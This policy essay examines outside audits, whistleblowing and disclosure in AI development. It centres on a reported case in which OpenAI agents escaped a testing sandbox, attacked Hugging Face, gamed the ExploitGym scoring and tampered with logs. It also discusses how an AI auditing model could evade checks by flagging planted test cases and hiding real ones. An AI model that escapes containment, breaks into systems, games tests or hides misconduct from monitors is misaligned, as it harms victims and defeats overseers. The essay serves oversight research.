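The assessors do not claim to have employee-level access. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo says a truly independent assessment would need employee-level access, including all the data, logs and documents that would be useful even if the developer tried to conceal unfavourable information. It still calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

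OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they can request official statements about things they learned informally.

The reply has some merit, because nobody has much experience of placing outsiders inside an AI company for months. But at least one standard already covers the conditions under which evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum published it as AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document its pilot. A lack of standards also doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier. If the company had learned in the meantime that employee-like access was unworkable, it could have explained why.

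### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic had by then given METR wider access. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

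Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les* explains that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, when a question really requires it.

METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic would probably hesitate to make a redaction that METR was likely to call unjustified.

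Other evaluators have weaker rights under a system of three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.
- In the third, they have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

In October METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio was in the first tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

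Anthropic is also setting up an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A large consultancy can supply many more people than a nonprofit. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

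Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) describes how Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The company admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic selected METR, wrote the categories for redaction, and could end the arrangement. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

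Still, METR can examine Anthropic's practices as well as its models and publish conclusions that the company dislikes. These are the strongest terms on access and publication of any embedded assessment described here.

### Six days at OpenAI

An earlier investigation shows what embedded researchers can achieve in little time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. The investigation was separate from the two organisations' review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer.

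OpenAI first invited the three for two days, starting on 29 July, and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The Indian Express reports that they could read the agents' logs only in the company's offices, where they stayed until ten each night. Cotra said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over those days, and that they did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. Their report would have missed one of its main findings if OpenAI had not invited them back.

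OpenAI also limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, although the incident lasted about two months. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole period in less depth. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the outside researchers had seen only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure revealed more about how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing it.

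The terms on publication were better. According to the opening of METR's report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026), the researchers noted any redactions by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. Scope and time seem to have restricted the report more than redactions did.

OpenAI eventually gave the researchers more than 1,000 transcripts, which the report describes as "extremely long". The researchers judged a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available. Three people each working 14 hours a day for six days could spend at most about 15 minutes on each transcript.

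According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they instead relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. Greenblatt wrote that the output of the agents doing the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk described these agents as "very credulous", because the reasoning of the agents they were studying often swayed them. They were also confused by code words that the hacking agents had invented, such as "ResetNexus".

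The researchers did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught it. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage in this case, but he expects that to change as models become more capable.

Auditors can reduce the risk by reading a random sample of the records themselves and by using an AI reader from another company. They can also add known examples of misconduct to the records and count how many the AI reader finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, they might estimate that it catches about 90% of similar cases. That estimate is reasonable if the reader misses cases only by mistake, but a model that was protecting other agents could report the planted examples, if it recognised them, and leave out the real ones.

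Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, METR called for companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones to find out why the model behaved as it did, The Decoder reported. METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations ideally, or at least to review them.

### Checking without publishing secrets

Letting auditors in is risky for developers, because an auditor who learns a valuable training method could take it to a rival. One way to reduce the risk is to let auditors read secrets only on the developer's premises. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Both researchers were accompanied on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices "never left the premises", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

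Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team under a stricter confidentiality agreement. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

Under these precautions, auditors lose the help of colleagues who might have noticed something, and an escort may discourage an employee from speaking frankly. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would remove the escort when an escort does the most harm.

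A cryptographic commitment solves a narrower problem. It lets a developer prove later that it has not changed a document, without showing the document to the public. Suppose a developer has a plan *m* listing 40 tests that it intends to run. It adds a long random number *r* and puts both through a hash function *H*, a standard calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code:

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

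The developer publishes only the code *c*, which reveals almost nothing about the plan. The random number stops outsiders from guessing likely plans and comparing their codes with *c*. Six months later, the developer gives *r* and *m* to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed a single character of the plan, the code will not match, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different plan with the same code.

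If the auditor then receives results for only 37 tests, it knows that three are missing. It can say so publicly without naming the tests. This would make it much harder for a developer to run many tests and report only the flattering ones.

The same method works for a large set of records. The developer calculates a code for each log, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code remains, which it publishes. With about a million logs, this takes 20 rounds. The auditor picks logs at random, and for each one the developer supplies the log and the 20 other codes needed to recalculate the published one. If the developer had altered 1% of its logs after publishing the code, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered log, which would fail the check.

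A commitment cannot show that a record was true or complete when the developer committed to it. The developer could leave out its worst logs before calculating the code. It could also commit to several test plans and reveal only the one that suited it, unless it had to publish a single commitment by a fixed date. Committing to each log automatically as it is created would reduce these risks, but an auditor would have to inspect the system that does this.

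Auditors could also use commitments for their own work. METR and Redwood gave their full monitoring report only to OpenAI. If they had published a code for it, a court or regulator that later obtained a copy could have checked that the copy matched the original.

### Audits by accord and by law

The embedded assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both companies signed in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to ITPro, OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls" and says its four pilots support that commitment.

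thezvi finds it plausible that the pilots satisfy the accord. If he is right, a developer can comply while choosing its own auditor, limiting the questions and approving the employees whom the auditor may interview. The clause may still be useful, since a company that had no outside auditor at all would be visibly out of line with its promise.

California has started to regulate the auditors, through SB 813 and its companion law on registration, AB 1405. Buyers can use a register to see who is in the business, but an auditor who is both registered and designated under SB 813 would still have to negotiate access to a developer's records.

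A law that made audits compulsory would need to set a minimum scope that included internal deployment and compliance with the company's own framework. Otherwise, developers could satisfy it with a six-week review of a few models. The law would also need to give auditors the right to see relevant logs and hold private interviews, and to limit redactions to stated categories. The state could receive the unredacted report, as OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's.

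Somebody would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke the accreditation of auditors that did poor work. It would need to see the same confidential records as the auditors it checked.

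## Information from employees, victims and investigators

Employees, victims and public investigators can reveal information without a developer's consent, whereas auditors and readers of system cards depend on what the developer agrees to show them. Employees can act as whistleblowers by reporting wrongdoing or danger to the authorities, the public or someone else with the power to act. Victims can publish accounts of how a model harmed them. Public investigators can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or answer questions.

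| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Skipped tests, overruled objections, near misses | Events in other teams; proof, if the documents have to stay in the office |
| Victim | That an attack happened, how it worked and what the attacker took | Whose model did it, why, and what warnings the developer had |
| Investigator with a subpoena | Internal messages, logs and decisions | Anything that nobody wrote down or that the investigator did not know to ask for |

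### How the attack on Hugging Face came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. The agents worked in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, but they broke out and attacked Hugging Face in search of material that would help them pass. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
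|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | Some OpenAI staff |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, and they decide that it need not stop | Some OpenAI staff |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, repair it and resume the tests | OpenAI, and the maker of the server's software |
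| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that the agents were its own | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs | The public, now including the warnings in May and June |

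Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which showed how the agents got in and which credentials they took, but it did not know which model powered them. The commercial models it first tried for the analysis refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use a model that it could run on its own computers.

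OpenAI learned of its role in the attack partly by accident. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July.) On 19 July an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems started an investigation, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

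If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI would probably still have found the credentials on 20 July, because the alert came from its own systems. The two companies might then have worked out the rest. But the public would have depended on one of them choosing to disclose the attack, and California's reporting law might not have required OpenAI to do so. If the agents had also stopped after 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July, and OpenAI might not have discovered the attack until much later.

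The attack on Hugging Face was already in the news when OpenAI realised that it was responsible. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI announced its role the next day, but Hugging Face remained the better source of information for some time afterwards. On 29 July, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts.

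Few victims are as well equipped as Hugging Face. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical company has a 20% chance of noticing an AI agent in its systems, and that half of those that notice say so publicly. An attack on one company would then have a 10% chance of becoming public through its victim, and an attack on five would have a 41% chance if the companies' responses were independent. Even then, the public would learn that AI agents had attacked, but not whose agents they were.

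The agents' motives were visible only in OpenAI's logs, which Greenblatt and METR researchers examined. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

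OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine the period from 7 to 13 July. That leaves out what staff saw in May and their decision in June to let the test continue. It also leaves out the decision to resume testing after the server takeover, unless OpenAI made that decision on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand in early July how significant the message board was. These admissions are more believable because they count against the company, but outsiders have only its word that they are complete.

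### When the victim does not know

The complaint in California's lawsuit against OpenAI describes another case, in which OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the complaint mentions foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The Australian case involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the notice came months after the access.

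Hugging Face could close the security hole, change its credentials and warn its users within days. An organisation that learns of an intrusion months later has left the hole open until then, unless it fixed it for another reason. It may also have lost the evidence. If a website keeps its access records for 90 days and learns of an intrusion after 100, it cannot check the developer's account of what the agents read.

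According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), OpenAI said by early October that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving unauthorised access, though not all of them had lost confidential information. Even Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, so most of these organisations probably relied on OpenAI to tell them. OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity in the months after that attack, so Hugging Face's alertness may have helped many other victims. OpenAI might not have searched as widely or as soon without the publicity.

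### What the law protects

Employees may know of a danger long before it harms anyone, but they can lose a great deal by speaking about it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

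*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the letter's signatories objected to broad confidentiality agreements and to a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but most of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from using contracts or threats of punishment to stop certain employees from reporting dangers or violations. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with their directors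 every quarter.

The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out an engineer in another department who discovers a problem. It also protects only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager of the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, which excludes reports to journalists and outside auditors.

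If a dismissed employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

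The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. It would protect them if they reported a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. A contractor at a testing firm like Irregular would gain some protection that SB 53 does not give. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

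### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's response. Wang had promoted "pacing", the idea of slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety can catch up.

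In September, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the METR investigation. Some of the three had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

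The table also draws on KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and on the statements printed in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The reasons were a pretext, and the company punished them for speaking up or working with outsiders |
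| Contact with outside researchers | The violations went beyond this work | Korbak says that talking to METR was his job; Balesni says that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt |
| Signal | The company had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
| An executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | Wang says that she had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
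| Evidence | An internal investigation found "a significant breach of trust" | They never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled |

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements. A company has the right to dismiss someone who leaks its model designs, but an accusation of leaking would also be a convenient way to remove a critic. The internal investigation's findings could show which happened here, but only OpenAI has them.

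The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever side is right. If staff do not know why their colleagues were dismissed, their safest course is to avoid outside researchers. The three wrote in their letter that dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", as NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reported. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in dispute with the company, but such fear would be reasonable.

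Korbak wants developers to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would protect both employees and company secrets, and would take few resources. SB 53 is no substitute for them, because a conversation with METR is not a protected report. A researcher's warning to their own manager might be protected if it concerned a catastrophic risk.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state accuses OpenAI of violating its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also accuses OpenAI of public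 nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta refers to "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have harmed nobody. The figure also can't show whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals, because no other developer has published a comparable count.

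Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, though IBTimes UK dates it to October. The state complains that OpenAI provided only "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

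If that is accurate, two months of legal pressure produced less detail about most incidents than Hugging Face published about one of them within two weeks. A company can object that a subpoena is too broad or covers privileged material, and the state then has to ask a court to order compliance. A lawsuit gives the state further powers to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so the state may rely on employees to tell it which documents to request.

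According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour, and would continue to work with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

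The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total would be much larger if the court instead counted, for example, each person a false statement reached. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

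Congress may make its own demands. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies.

### Does exposure make staff write less down?

If internal documents can be exposed, employees may put fewer safety concerns in writing. An engineer who writes "I think this test is unsafe" creates a document that a prosecutor can demand and a newspaper can print. Company lawyers may advise her to raise the concern in conversation instead. The company and its auditors then have a poorer record of the company's problems.

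Suppose staff have 100 safety concerns in a year. If nothing ever leaves the company, they write down 90. If a fifth of written concerns eventually come out, staff might respond by writing down only 60. Outsiders would then see 12 concerns, but the company's safety team would lose its record of 30. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the 12 lead anyone to fix a problem that the company would have ignored.

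Companies also have an incentive to withhold safety findings. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and an OpenAI research paper that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at a rival company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

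Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report their mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before circulating the lessons. People have a reason to report because the FAA does not use the reports to punish them, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days.

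A similar system for AI might have helped in May 2026, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet. A neutral body could have received the report, recognised the danger and warned other developers to check their sandboxes. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on 21 July that would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

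Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies train leading models, and perhaps ten people at one of them saw a given failure. An employer could often guess who had written a report, so a reporting system would need to protect reporters from dismissal as well as remove their names. Because the published lessons would be anonymised, like the states' incident summaries, they would not help buyers and insurers choose between companies.

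Aviation does not extend this protection to accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, can subpoena evidence, and publishes reports that name the airline. By law, nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, though the facts behind it remain available to the victims. Under similar rules for AI, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would lead to an investigation and a public report, while what the OpenAI team saw in May could be reported confidentially.

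## Does publishing results change behaviour in other industries?

A crash report that names the airline is meant to inform passengers and make airlines more careful. Economists have tested whether publication makes restaurants, employers, mines and hospitals more careful.

A firm can respond to published results by improving its practice, raising its score without improving its practice, or avoiding whatever lowers the score.

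| Response | A restaurant | A heart surgeon | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better practice | Repairs its refrigerator | Improves her technique | Repairs a weak safeguard |
| Better-looking score | Persuades the inspector to overlook a fault | Records more illnesses for each patient, so that deaths look less avoidable | Trains its model on questions like those in the test |
| Avoidance | Drops oysters from the menu | Turns away the sickest patients | Leaves out a test or keeps a model internal |

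All three can raise the published score, so researchers need a separate measure of harm, such as injuries or deaths, to tell them apart. Avoidance is sometimes harmless or even useful, as when a restaurant protects diners by dropping a risky dish, but turning away a sick patient does not help the patient.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving each restaurant a grade card after its inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but diners had rarely seen the results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used inspection records, sales-tax data and hospital admissions to study what changed.

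Before restaurants displayed grade cards, a restaurant's sales did not change when its hygiene score changed. Where cities required restaurants to display the card, sales rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants. For a restaurant with average sales of about $260,000 a year, an A added nearly $15,000 in annual sales. The comparison group was restaurants still waiting for their first card. Because the county timed its inspections at random, this is fairly strong evidence that diners cared about the grades.

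Inspection scores rose by 4.40 points, or 5.3%. This result is less certain because every restaurant received a card at its next inspection, so Jin and Leslie could only compare scores before and after the cards. They allowed for two changes in the scoring rules, but the television report may also have prompted some restaurants to clean up.

Lenient grading probably explains some of the rise in scores. Before the grade cards, the scores formed a smooth curve. Afterwards, a large number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors most likely ignored a small violation when a restaurant would otherwise have just missed an A. But restaurants also had about 19% fewer structural faults, such as poor ventilation or broken lavatories. An inspector cannot easily overlook these, because the next inspector would see them too, so restaurants probably made some real repairs.

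Restaurant grading has had problems in other cities too. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

Some cities in Los Angeles County initially let restaurants choose whether to display their grade cards. Scores there rose by 3.25 points, nearly as much as under compulsory display. This fits Grossman's argument about silence, but Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon, as it did in most of these cities within a year. Sales in the voluntary cities did not differ clearly by grade. Diners may have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection, which would have let B and C restaurants hide their grades.

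### Did the grades prevent illness?

Jin and Leslie's best-known finding was that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the debates it identified about adopting restaurant grades. The result was also a central example in *Full Disclosure*, a book on American disclosure rules.

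Ho and colleagues collected 26 years of hospital data instead of five, along with official reports of illness. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards. The main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Cases peaked in about 1994 and then fell across the region, probably in large part because egg producers tightened safety measures. Neighbouring Orange County introduced no grades, but its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

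Ho and colleagues tested Jin and Leslie's method by applying it to the rest of Southern California as though those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found almost the same apparent effect there.

They also found a mistake in the formula. Let *F* be the change in the logarithm of foodborne admissions after 1998, and *D* the same change for other digestive disorders. The effect of the grades is the extra change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles (*LA*) over the comparison area (*C*), minus the extra change in other digestive admissions:

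effect = (*F*<sub>LA</sub> − *F*<sub>C</sub>) − (*D*<sub>LA</sub> − *D*<sub>C</sub>)

The figures with the rest of Southern California as the comparison area are:

| Change in log admissions | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The effect is therefore about 0.01 (0.02 before rounding), which is practically zero. Jin and Leslie's formula used the same trend for both kinds of illness in the comparison area, in effect replacing −0.19 and +0.09 with their average, −0.05. On the same data, their formula gives an effect of −0.28, which would mean the grades cut foodborne admissions by about 24%.

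Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, still found a marked decline in foodborne illness in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but no statistically significant decline relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that illness had been falling across the region since 1994, and that any such benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Their answer is convincing, because grading in Los Angeles is unlikely to have improved restaurant hygiene in San Diego, 120 miles away, within three months.

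The reanalysis does not rule out a health benefit from the grades. Its estimate for compulsory display, compared with the rest of Southern California in 1995–1999, is zero with a standard error of 0.10, so the data are consistent with a fall of up to about 18%. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on sales and inspection scores. The cards probably led to some better practice and some better-looking scores, but nobody has shown that they reduced illness.

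### Naming employers and mines

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the US, began issuing press releases about employers it had fined heavily. The threshold was usually $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used this threshold to measure the effect of publicity.

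OSHA issues a press release when an employer's fine is above a cutoff. An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson therefore compared workplaces around employers just above the cutoff with workplaces around those just below it. He found that after a press release, other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance by the same amount.

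This is strong evidence that employers' practices improved, because chance largely decided which employers near the cutoff received publicity, and injuries fell along with violations. Johnson calls the effect on the firm the regulator names specific deterrence, and the effect on other firms general deterrence. Most of the benefit of a press release may therefore come from changes at firms it doesn't mention.

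Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly feared their own workers, who could respond to bad publicity in costly ways. In an interview with the American Economic Association, he discussed whether workers might use social media to publicise bad practices. The association noted that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may make press releases less effective.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already find these records elsewhere, so *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could study the effect of putting known facts in front of investors. It compared mines whose owners had to report to the SEC with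 mines whose owners did not.

Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the affected mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity also fell, which supports the view that the mines changed how they worked, because just making the figures look better would not have slowed the digging.

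Investors had a reason to read the reports. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early study of the same rule, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39% after it disclosed an imminent danger order. That is about $20 million for a company worth $5 billion. Inspectors issue these orders when a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment.

The mining evidence is weaker than Johnson's because the mines that had to report were not chosen at random. In April 2010, an explosion had killed 29 men at the Upper Big Branch mine, which was owned by a publicly listed company. Other listed companies may have had reasons besides the reporting requirement to improve safety at the same time.

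An experiment in San Francisco also suggests that it matters where results are published. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that adding the city's hygiene scores to the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive a second one.

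### Surgeons who avoid sick patients

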